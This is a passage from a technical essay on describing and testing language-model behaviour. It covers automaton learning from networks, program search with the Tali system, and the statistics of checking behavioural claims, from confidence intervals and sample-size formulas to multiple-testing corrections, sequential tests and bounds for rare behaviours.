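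These error figures also depend only on which token is most likely, not on its probability, so an automaton that gave a token a probability of 0.9 when the network gave it 0.6 would count as correct. Weiss and colleagues avoided probabilistic scores because one of the competing methods doesn't always return valid probabilities.

### Why a tolerance doesn't define groups

Suppose three prefixes have rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.15. The rates 0.4 and 0.6 both match 0.5 but don't match each other, so the prefix with rate 0.5 could share a state with either of the others. Exact equality never causes this problem, because if $a=b$ and $b=c$, then $a=c$.

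Weiss and colleagues split the groups until every pair of rows in a group matches and each token leads from a group to only one other group. The result is a valid automaton that stays within the tolerance on every prefix in the table. But a different initial grouping could give a different automaton, so two testers with the same data might report different states.

The result also depends on the tolerance. On one competition language, a tolerance of 0.1 produced an automaton with a single state and an error of 38%. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no cut-off for rare tokens, the automaton had 152 states and an error of 9%. In the two-state medicines example, a tolerance of 0.25 would merge the states and hide the model's memory.

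Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA*, replaced the tolerance with fixed intervals. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal parts and treat two distributions as equivalent if, for every symbol, their probabilities fall in the same part. With $\kappa=3$, the rates 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so the three prefixes belong to the same group. Each prefix belongs to exactly one group, so the algorithm needs no clustering. It stores its results in a tree instead of a table. On randomly generated automata, the algorithm was orders of magnitude more efficient than a clustering method similar to that of Weiss and colleagues.

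The disadvantage of grouping rates into intervals is that the boundaries are arbitrary. With $\kappa=2$, rates of 0.49 and 0.51 fall in different groups, while 0.51 and 0.99 fall in the same one. Weiss and colleagues considered intervals but decided against them for this sort of reason.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, show that a tolerance can keep a learning algorithm from finishing, which is a more serious problem than arbitrary grouping. They describe a model with one symbol, whose probability of continuing is 0.4 at some lengths and 0.6 at others. An automaton with a single state and a constant probability of 0.5 stays within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But if the lengths with 0.4 get increasingly far apart, infinitely many prefixes don't match one another, so an algorithm that compares prefixes could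 keep finding new states forever, although one state would do. With a true equivalence, such as fixed intervals, their algorithm finishes whenever the number of groups is finite, and it produces the smallest automaton equivalent to the model.

### Queries about whole strings

Some systems reveal the probability of a complete string but not of each next token. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) presents an algorithm that infers next-token probabilities from complete-string probabilities. This is difficult because the probability of the complete string YN includes the probability of stopping there, whereas the probability that a string begins with YN is a sum over all its continuations. The algorithm builds a tree of the strings it has queried and improves its estimates as the tree grows.

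On ten networks from a 2023 competition, their automata had between 10 and 91 states, while the winners' had between 55 and 1,412. The smaller automata were less accurate in every case. On one network, the 21-state automaton had about four times the mean squared error of the winners' 866-state automaton. On another, the 38-state automaton had about 170 times the error of the winners' 1,412-state automaton.

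Baumgartner and Verwer merge states if the predicted probability of each string stays within 0.0001 of the true one. This tolerance is strict for short strings and very lax for long ones. In the two-state medicines example, each sequence of 20 answers has a probability below 0.0001, so an automaton could be badly wrong about the twentieth answer and still meet the tolerance. Weiss and colleagues avoid this problem by using conditional probabilities.

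### Automata from a constrained GPT-2

A small alphabet makes these methods practical, and a developer can create one by restricting which symbols a model can output. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. A hand-written automaton specifies which symbols are allowed at each point, and the software sets the probability of all others to zero.

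In one test, GPT-2 had to complete "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields. Only the two most likely fields were kept. The researchers used two settings of the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. One setting puts a space before each word, which makes "medicine" one token instead of three.

| Text | With the space | Without the space |
|---|---|---|
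| "The man was trained in" | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| "The woman was trained in" | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

Engineering appears only for the man with the space and only for the woman without it, so a claim about gender bias based on either column alone would be unreliable. The figures are shares of the top two fields, so 0.57 isn't the probability that the unrestricted GPT-2 would write "medicine".

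Carrasco and colleagues then had GPT-2 write numbers between 0 and 1 one digit at a time, and compared 10,000 of them with 10,000 from the learned automaton. Statistical tests found no significant difference in the numbers or their lengths. When GPT-2 could instead use any of its 994 numeric tokens, a coarse test still found no difference but finer tests clearly did, so the automaton was a rougher approximation for the larger set of tokens.

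### Estimating every entry from samples

All these methods need probabilities, which some current models don't output. Token probabilities also don't give the rate of a behaviour in free text, so an automaton whose symbols are behaviour labels has to rely on samples.

A tester can still fill in the table. To estimate the rate of Y after the history YY, the tester sends the model a conversation with two such answers, samples the next answer many times and labels the results. But sampling error can make matching rows look different and different rows look the same. With 100 samples per estimate and a tolerance of 0.1, two histories with the same true rate of 0.40 would fail to match about 13% of the time, and histories with true rates of 0.40 and 0.20 would wrongly match about 7% of the time. Sorting the estimates into fixed intervals doesn't solve this. With five intervals, one boundary is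 at 0.40, and an estimate of a true rate of 0.40 from 100 samples would fall below it 46% of the time.

With 1,000 samples per estimate, the errors in matching almost disappear. The three-state example requires rates for 11 histories, so the table would take 11,000 labelled answers, not counting any check of the finished automaton. A labelled history such as "YY" also stands for very many pairs of actual answers, and the next rate may depend on which pair the tester uses.

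Learners like ALERGIA have a harder task because they receive only complete sequences and can't request more samples after a chosen history, so they get very little data about rare states. Weiss and colleagues cite a method of this kind that needs about 13 million samples for an automaton with two states and two symbols. That is probably far more than most two-state automata would need in practice, because the method comes with a mathematical guarantee.

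### Searching for the text of a program

The search that produced the rock-paper-scissors programs also learned from samples of recorded moves. Earlier, in *Learning Probabilistic Programs*, Perov and Wood (2014) tried to recover programs whose samples resemble observed ones. Their software generates a candidate program from a grammar, runs it many times and compares its output with the target. It then makes random changes to the program and tends to keep those that improve the match. To find a program for the normal distribution, for example, it compared the mean, variance and two measures of shape over 10,000 runs.

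One experiment tested whether software could find a program that takes a number $p$ and returns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The software generated candidate programs from a grammar whose probabilities came from human-written programs for other distributions. A person would write this program by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is less than $p$. The software found another exact solution, though few readers would see at a glance that it is correct. It draws a number $u$ uniformly between $p-1$ and $p$, and returns 1 if the square root of $p/u$ is greater than 1. This happens exactly when $u$ is positive, which has probability $p$.

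The search also returned a program that compares 1 with a random number between $\sqrt{p}$ and $p+\cos p$. It returns 1 with probability 0.56 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.74 when $p$ is 0.7. The paper's example code tests candidates on 100 draws for each value of $p$, often too few to detect errors of this size. The search did not find a good approximation to another target, the beta distribution, in the time available.

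Another weakness of comparing output summaries is that very different programs can have the same summary, just as very different models can have the same aggregate rate.

### Tali

Tali, the system Stanek and Murali use to learn their tree-generating programs, came out in November 2026. It avoids such summaries by calculating the probability that a program assigns to each observed tree. Tali requires every recursive call to produce part of the output, so the size of the observed tree limits how many random choices the calculation has to consider.

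The search starts from a program that gives every training tree a probability above zero. Otherwise nearly every candidate would give some tree a probability of zero, and the scores couldn't guide the search. Tali then replaces parts of the program at random. It accepts every change that improves the score and, to avoid getting stuck, some that worsen it. Finally, it fits the numbers in the best programs and chooses among them using separate validation data.

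The score is mainly the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the values that a program's adjustable numbers could take. An extra number spreads this average over more possibilities, so it raises the score only if it improves the fit enough. For a single rate, with all values equally likely beforehand, the marginal likelihood of a particular sequence with $k$ yes labels out of $n$ is

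$$\int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

Suppose 2 of the 10 answers that follow a Y include the advice, and 4 of the 10 that follow an N do. A description with one rate for all 20 answers has a marginal likelihood 1.4 times that of a description with two rates. If the counts are 20 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, the proportions are the same, but the description with two rates has a marginal likelihood about 19 times that of the description with one. Tali also penalises programs that are long or may never finish.

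Stanek and Murali tested Tali on 10, 30, 100 and 300 training trees. Some of the data came from programs they had written. The table shows how much higher Tali's and a transformer's log loss per tree was than the true program's. The transformer had trained on 10,000 random valid trees before training on the same data as Tali.

| Training trees | Simple recursive patterns: Tali | Transformer | Each value close to the one above it: Tali | Transformer |
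|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.37 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 0.46 |

For simple patterns, 100 trees were nearly enough to recover the true distribution. For data where each value depends on the one above it, Tali rarely found the right program, and more data didn't help. Tali's figures also exclude test trees to which its program gave zero probability, since these would make the log loss infinite. With 10 training trees, this excluded 7% to 12% of the test trees.

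The other tests used real regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and real database queries. Between 51% and 54% of the regular expressions that Tali's programs generated were valid, against 10% to 24% for the transformer. The programs followed local rules well. After 300 training trees, they put the larger number first only 0.5% of the time in a pattern that allows between $m$ and $n$ repeats. They handled connections between distant parts poorly, and 77% of their references to an earlier group in the pattern were invalid. A transformer trained on the full set of over 100,000 trees did far better, so data on this scale can make up for the lack of built-in structure.

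Tali summarises structured datasets, and Stanek and Murali have not shown that it can describe the behaviour of a language model. To use it this way, a tester would first have to turn each answer or conversation into a tree. This is easy for database queries that a model writes, because software can parse them. For the medicines model, the tree could be a list of turns, each labelled with the kind of question and the behaviour, but a person or a judge model would have to supply the labels.

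The tester would also have to separate the model's behaviour from the user's. Tali learns the distribution of whole trees, so a program for these conversations would also predict which questions people ask, and predicting the questions better might improve its fit more than describing the answers would. The tester could avoid this by fixing the order of the questions and learning a separate program for each order, or by extending Tali to take the questions as input.

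Tali is probably suited to some behaviours of language models, such as one whose rate depends on the previous answer, but others resemble the data that it handled badly. For example, an answer that begins "Here are five tips" and then lists five is like one of the test languages, in which the first item gives the length of the list. Tali did poorly on the group of tests that included this language, even with 300 trees.

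## How many samples does it take to check a claim?

A description of a model may come from a search like Tali's or from someone who read a few answers. Either way it may be wrong, and we check it by drawing more samples. One sample is enough to settle some claims, while others take thousands.

### Claims that one sample can settle

One exception is enough to refute an exact rule, such as the claim that the medicines model always advises seeing a doctor when it answers a question about symptoms. A person should read the exception before rejecting the rule, in case the answer was mislabelled. One example is also enough to prove that the model sometimes leaves the advice out, but even a thousand answers with the advice can't refute that claim, since the next one might not have it.

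If the tester can see the token probabilities, an example of a behaviour gives a lower bound on its rate, as well as showing that it sometimes happens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find for a prompt. The true rate of harmful answers can't be lower than this sum, provided the labels are right. For a long answer the bound is tiny, about one in 30,000 for the 200-token answer in the first section. But if the opening of an answer is already harmful, every continuation counts too, so the tester can use the much higher probability of the opening.

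The claim that the model gives the advice 30% of the time fits neither pattern. If it were true, 20 answers in a row with the advice would have a probability of about one in 29 billion, which is still not zero. As *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) puts it, random samples are logically consistent with every claim about probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that scientific theories must be refutable, concluded that scientists have to decide to treat very improbable outcomes as ruled out, but he was reluctant to say how improbable they had to be.

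Statisticians deal with this by fixing an error rate in advance. A test at the 5% level rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* calls a claim falsifiable if, for any error rate above zero, there is a test that stays within that rate and, if the claim is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as samples accumulate. "The coin is fair" is falsifiable in this sense, but "the coin is biased" isn't, because no number of flips can distinguish a fair coin from one with a slight enough bias. For the same reason, a tester can refute "the rate is 30%" or "the rate is at most 1%", but not "the rate is above zero", which is what "sometimes" means. A plain generic can't be tested this way until someone specifies a rate.

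A larger sample can occasionally make a test worse. Suppose someone claims that a behaviour has a rate of at most 10%, and the true rate is 30%. With 20 samples, a test at the 5% level rejects the claim if the behaviour appears five or more times, which has a probability of 76%. With 21 samples, five or more occurrences would have a probability of 5.2% if the rate were 10%, so the test requires six, and the probability of rejection falls to 64%. Someone who tries to replicate a correct result with more samples could therefore be less likely to confirm it. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* proves that every falsifiable claim has tests for which such drops in the probability of rejection are as small as the tester likes.

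### From a count to an interval

A confidence interval contains all the rates that a test would not reject. Suppose $x$ of $n$ independent samples show the behaviour, and each had the same probability $p$ of doing so. The number of occurrences $X$ then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P_p(X=j) = \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, has a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$ that solve

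$$P_{p_L}(X \ge x) = 0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{p_U}(X \le x) = 0.025.$$

At the lower limit, a count as high as the observed one would be a 2.5% event. At the upper limit, a count as low as the observed one would be. For 3 occurrences in 5 samples, the first equation is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025,$$

which gives $p_L = 0.147$. The second gives $p_U = 0.947$, so "3 of 5" is compatible with any rate from 15% to 95%.

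The interval misses the true rate only if the count is unusually low or high. By construction, each of these has a probability of at most 2.5%, whatever the true rate, so the interval contains it at least 95% of the time. Software computes the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution.

Counts are whole numbers, so the exact interval usually covers the truth more often than it needs to, and is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta, in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer others for most purposes, including one that Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927. With $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

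$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}.$$

The Wilson interval comes from testing each possible rate with a normal approximation, using the spread that rate would produce. The common textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, instead uses the spread estimated from the samples. If all the samples agree, that estimate is zero, so the interval has zero width.

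A fourth method, Hoeffding's bound, makes fewer assumptions. For independent samples with scores anywhere between 0 and 1,

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

so the 95% margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. It works for partial scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, and the tester can calculate it before drawing any samples. Scholten and colleagues use a margin of the same form, $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$, to limit how often an unlearned model reveals more than a given share of the information. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of error.

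| 95% interval | 3 of 5 | 0 of 20 | 605 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 17% to 103% | 0% to 0% | 57.5% to 63.5% |
| Wilson | 23% to 88% | 0% to 16% | 57.4% to 63.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 15% to 95% | 0% to 17% | 57.4% to 63.5% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 100% | 0% to 30% | 56.2% to 64.8% |

With 1,000 samples and a rate near 60%, the first three methods hardly differ. The textbook interval is unreliable with small samples or rare behaviours. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate that the interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 samples but only 79.2% with 592. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of language models with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The textbook interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson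 interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

That advice suits ordinary rates, but when a behaviour is rare, a single occurrence can push the Wilson interval's lower limit above the true rate. Brown and colleagues show that the interval's coverage can fall to about 84% when the expected number of occurrences is around 0.18. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, and its extra width is roughly $1/n$, or 5 percentage points with 20 samples and 0.1 with 1,000. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives formulas for this width and for the extra samples needed to offset it. For a safety claim checked with a few hundred samples or more, the guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

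### No occurrences

If the behaviour never appears in $n$ samples, the upper limit has a simple formula. A rate of $p$ produces no occurrences with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Samples, none with the behaviour | Highest rate compatible at 95% confidence | If the limit comes from a two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 52% |
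| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.037% |

The values in the last column are higher because the 5% error of a two-sided interval is split equally between the lower and upper limits. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided formula, and Scholten and colleagues use the one-sided formula, so their limits differ slightly for the same data.

Both columns apply only to the source of the samples. If the 1,000 samples all answer one prompt, the 0.3% limit applies to that prompt alone. If each answers a different prompt drawn at random from June's traffic, the limit applies to the aggregate rate over that traffic, and a few prompts could still have very high rates.

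### Margins and comparisons

When a behaviour is common, the tester usually wants to know its rate to within some margin $E$. Solving the textbook formula for the number of samples gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

A margin of 3 percentage points near a rate of 50% requires about 1,070 samples. Halving the margin requires four times as many. Hoeffding's bound would require about 2,050 samples for the 3-point margin, because it assumes nothing about the rate. The one to ten samples per request that Larsen recommends are enough to find the most common label, but far too few to estimate a rate.

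Comparing two rates takes more samples, because both have errors. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. To detect a difference between the rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

samples, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 690 per group. With only 100 per group, the power would be about 19%, so a tester who found no significant difference would have learned very little.

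In the medicines example, version 3.2 gives the advice in 57.8% of answers on June's mix of questions, compared with 60.5% for version 3.1. Detecting this difference takes about 5,200 answers from each version if each answers its own random prompts. Much of the noise comes from the prompts, since one version may happen to get more questions about symptoms. Giving both versions the same prompts removes most of this noise, so about 2,300 prompts are enough, with one answer from each version to each prompt.

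When both versions answer the same prompts, nearly all the remaining noise in this example comes from the random sampling of answers. The tester could then use about 230 prompts with ten answers each and do as well as with 2,300 prompts with one answer each. This works because the two versions differ by nearly the same amount on every prompt. If the new version had changed drastically on a few prompts and not at all on the rest, the tester would need more prompts to find those few.

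*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that real comparisons often resemble the favourable case. For most pairs of models and most benchmarks in its data, the variance from the draws exceeds the variance from the choice of questions when both models answer the same ones. In its example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models with accuracy of about 50% need to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

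### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

For a single model's aggregate rate, the choice is different. Suppose a tester draws $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each. For a prompt with rate $p(x)$, the average of the $k$ labels varies around $p(x)$ with variance $p(x)(1-p(x))/k$, and $p(x)$ itself varies from prompt to prompt. The two variances add up, and averaging over $m$ independent prompts divides the total by $m$:

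$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}{m} + \frac{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{mk}.$$

Extra answers reduce only the second term, while extra prompts reduce both. In the medicines example, the two numerators are 0.134 and 0.105. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
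| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.8 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

If a tester collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts and enters all 1,000 labels into a binomial formula, the standard error comes out at 1.5 points when the true figure is 3.8. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake on 16 models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. Intervals calculated by pooling all the answers were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. They were also about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems, where the choice of problems adds no uncertainty. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other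 could have been in either order.

They also calculated the most that repetition could achieve. Unlimited answers would reduce the variance by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}.$$

The median across models was 1.34, which narrows an interval by 14%. The interval would narrow by 23% for the real model that benefited most, and by 25% for the medicines model. Repetition helped the real models so little because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome on all five attempts.

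*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by two-thirds. Success rates on the programming problems were far from evenly spread, but other tasks may be closer. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which limits the variation between answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked for uses for plastic bottles and found that repeated draws accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance. It's therefore better to measure the variances within and between prompts on a small pilot than to assume them. The pilot needs only two or three answers per prompt, but a single answer can't separate the two variances.

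Repetition becomes more attractive when prompts are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write and check each one. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and an answer costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of answers per prompt is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]} \cdot \frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

For the medicines model, if a new prompt costs ten times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per prompt is about three. For the programming problems, five attempts per problem would be best only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as an attempt.

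The variance formula assumes that prompts are independent, which fails when prompts share a template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants per template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.65 percentage points when they came from 100 templates, 6.62 when they came from 20, and 9.24 when they came from 10. Intervals that treat the problems as independent stay the same width, so they miss the true score far more often when there are fewer templates. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, drawing 40 tasks in eight groups of five was no worse than drawing them without groups.

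One remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole groups. The tester repeatedly draws a new set of templates or prompts from the existing ones, keeps all the answers to each, and measures how much the result varies. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* adds that when the tester is comparing models, all the models' answers to a prompt must stay together. Otherwise the calculation loses the benefit of giving the models the same prompts.

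### Conditions thin the data

A tester can estimate a conditional rate only from the samples that meet its condition. If the tester draws 1,000 random prompts from the medicines model's usual mix, the Wilson intervals are as follows.

| Kind of prompt | Answers with the advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A (symptoms) | 475 of 500 | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| B (combining medicines) | 120 of 300 | 34.6% to 45.6% |
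| C (general facts) | 10 of 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |

The margin of error is 3 points for the overall rate but 5.5 points for the kind B rate. For kind C, the upper limit is more than three times the lower limit.

If a claim applies only under a rarer condition, far fewer of the samples test it. When Kempf and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with the original, their hypothesis about harmful advice applied to only 17 held-out pairs of answers and was right for all of them. When a hypothesis is right in all $n$ cases, the lower limit of the exact 95% interval for its accuracy is $0.025^{1/n}$, which is 80.5% for 17 cases.

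Another of their hypotheses, that the fine-tuned model writes shorter answers, was less accurate, at 94.2%, but applied to 82.6% of pairs. That makes 413 cases, with an interval from about 91% to 96%. The evidence for high accuracy is therefore better for this hypothesis than for the one that scored 100%. To show that the harmful-advice hypothesis is at least 95% accurate, a tester would need 72 cases without a mistake. At a frequency of 3.4%, that would take about 2,100 prompts.

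A tester who can choose the prompts doesn't have to wait for rare ones. In the medicines example, the tester could draw 1,000 prompts of kind C directly. Fixing the number of prompts of each kind also makes the overall estimate more precise. With exactly 500, 300 and 200 prompts of the three kinds, the standard error of the aggregate rate falls from 1.5 points to 1.0, because the mix no longer varies by chance. The tester still has to know each kind's real share of traffic to combine the three rates.

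### Claims that the data suggested

All these calculations assume that someone stated the claim before drawing the samples. Suppose a tester sorts 2,000 answers about combining medicines into 100 groups of 20, according to the user's city, and the true rate of answers with the advice is 40% in every city. There is an 88% chance that at least one city has 13 or more answers with the advice, a rate of 65% or higher. The exact interval for 13 of 20 runs from 41% to 85%, so it excludes the true rate. If the tester draws 20 fresh answers from that city, about 8 will include the advice.

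This is why Pope and colleagues test each claim on prompts that were not used to form it. Kempf and colleagues do the same, and also count how many of their hypotheses the judge accepts on the original answers, but only as a consistency check. Held-out answers to the original prompts would be a weaker test than answers to new prompts, because a claim may depend on some peculiarity of the original prompts.

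Fresh samples don't completely solve the problem when there are many claims to check. If we run independent tests of 20 true claims, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one claim will fail. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of claims. This increases the number of samples needed, but much more slowly than the number of claims. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 690 samples per group for one comparison, about 1,300 for 20 comparisons, and about 1,700 for 135.

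Pope and colleagues use a less strict correction that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed in 1995. Each sentence gets a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models behaved alike. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is at most $0.05 \times i/m$, and keeps the sentences up to that position. For knowledge editing, where about 41 of 135 sentences passed, the cut-off was about 0.015, compared with 0.0004 under Bonferroni. With this less strict cut-off, about two of the 41 sentences may be false.

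A sentence can also pass the test while describing only a small difference. The weakest sentences that passed in that experiment had an AUC of about 0.59, which would mean a gap of 18 percentage points between the models if the scores were yes-or-no.

### Stopping early

Samples cost money, so a tester may want to look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem clear. With an ordinary interval, this breaks the guarantee. A tester who checks after every 100 of 1,000 samples, and stops as soon as the interval excludes the claimed rate, will reject a true claim about 19% of the time instead of 5%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, replace the interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ with the property

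$$P(\text{the true rate lies outside } C_t \text{ for some } t) \le 0.05.$$

Since the whole series covers the truth with 95% probability, the tester can stop at any time for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to treat each possible rate as a bet. Suppose someone claims that the medicines model gives the advice in 30% of its answers to kind B, and the tester suspects 40%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 4/3 after each answer with the advice and by 6/7 after each answer without it. If the claim is true, the stake stays level on average, because

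$$0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{3} + 0.7 \times \tfrac{6}{7} = 1.$$

A stake that stays level on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, without having planned when to look. If the true rate is 40%, this takes roughly 140 answers on average. A one-sided test with a fixed sample and 80% power needs about as many, but it misses the difference one time in five, while the tester who bets can keep sampling. Running a similar bet against every possible rate, and keeping the rates whose stakes have not reached 20, gives a confidence sequence.

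The drawback is a wider interval at any given number of samples. Hsu and Shekhar try to narrow it by using older models' results to choose the most informative questions for a new model. The guarantee holds even if predictions from those results are poor. But on some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than their more elaborate rules, so this improvement is uncertain.

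Similar tests can determine when a system should stop generating answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) has a model answer a mathematics question repeatedly and stops once a test certifies that one answer has at least half of the probability, which is a frequency claim about a single prompt. Of the answers certified early, 94.5% were correct. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the test only certifies how often the model gives it.

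### Programs with many adjustable numbers

A program makes a prediction for every input, so it can fail in many ways. If it gives a probability of zero to something that happens, one sample refutes it. Otherwise the tester can compare its probabilities with those of a rival on the same fresh samples. For each sample, the tester divides the rival's probability by the program's. The product of these ratios is a stake of the kind described above, and the tester can reject the program if the product reaches 20.

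The number of samples needed depends greatly on the inputs. In the previous example, where one question about symptoms was followed by two about combining medicines, the program with memory was barely better than a list of three rates by turn. It would take about 150 such conversations, or 450 answers, to favour the program over the list by a factor of 20. If the question about symptoms comes second, their predictions differ so much that two conversations are usually enough.

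Samples that helped to fit a program can't be used to test it. Each adjustable number raises the natural logarithm of the probability of the fitted data by about one half, even if it describes nothing real. A program with 20 useless numbers will therefore give the data it was fitted to about $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times the probability that a simpler program without them gives. On a fresh set of the same size, it will typically do worse than the simpler program by a similar factor. This approximation holds when there are many samples for each adjustable number, and overfitting is usually worse when there are fewer.

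The costs in this table are for 95% confidence and correct labels, with one answer to each randomly drawn prompt unless stated otherwise.

| Claim | What refutes it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: "always" or "never" | One exception | About $3/r$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing an exception that occurs at rate $r$ |
| "Sometimes" | Nothing, but one example proves it | About $3/r$ samples for a 95% chance of an example |
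| Generic | Nothing definite, until someone states a rate | Depends on the rate |
| Frequency claim: "50%" | An interval that excludes the rate | About 1,070 samples for a margin of 3 points |
| Upper limit: "at most 1%" | An interval that lies wholly above the limit | About 300 samples with no occurrence to support the claim |
| Conditional rate: "40% for kind B" | An interval from samples that meet the condition | About 1,020 such samples for a margin of 3 points, or 3,400 random prompts if 30% meet the condition |
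| Difference: "10% against 15%" | An interval for the difference that excludes the claimed one | About 690 samples per group to tell the two rates apart with 80% power |
| Program | An outcome it called impossible, or a rival that predicts fresh samples much better | Between 2 and 150 conversations in the medicines example, depending on the order of the questions |

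## What can be claimed about a behaviour that never appeared in the samples?

Suppose the medicines model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer out of a million (an invented rate). A tester who reads 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous recommendation, and may report that they never observed the behaviour. Over a billion uses, the model would still recommend a dangerous dose about 1,000 times.

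The tester's 10,000 clean samples are also compatible with a much higher rate. The zero-occurrence bound puts the upper limit at 0.03%, or 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion. If the rate were one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of finding even one example. A judge model's false alarms among those answers could easily outnumber the real cases.

Large companies can collect samples of this size, but there is still a limit to how rare a behaviour they can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation experiments that used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and warns that these experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of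 appearing in a sample of one million.

A low aggregate rate may also come from a few prompts that often produce the behaviour. In that case, the tester needs to find those prompts, and drawing more answers to the prompts already tested won't help.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

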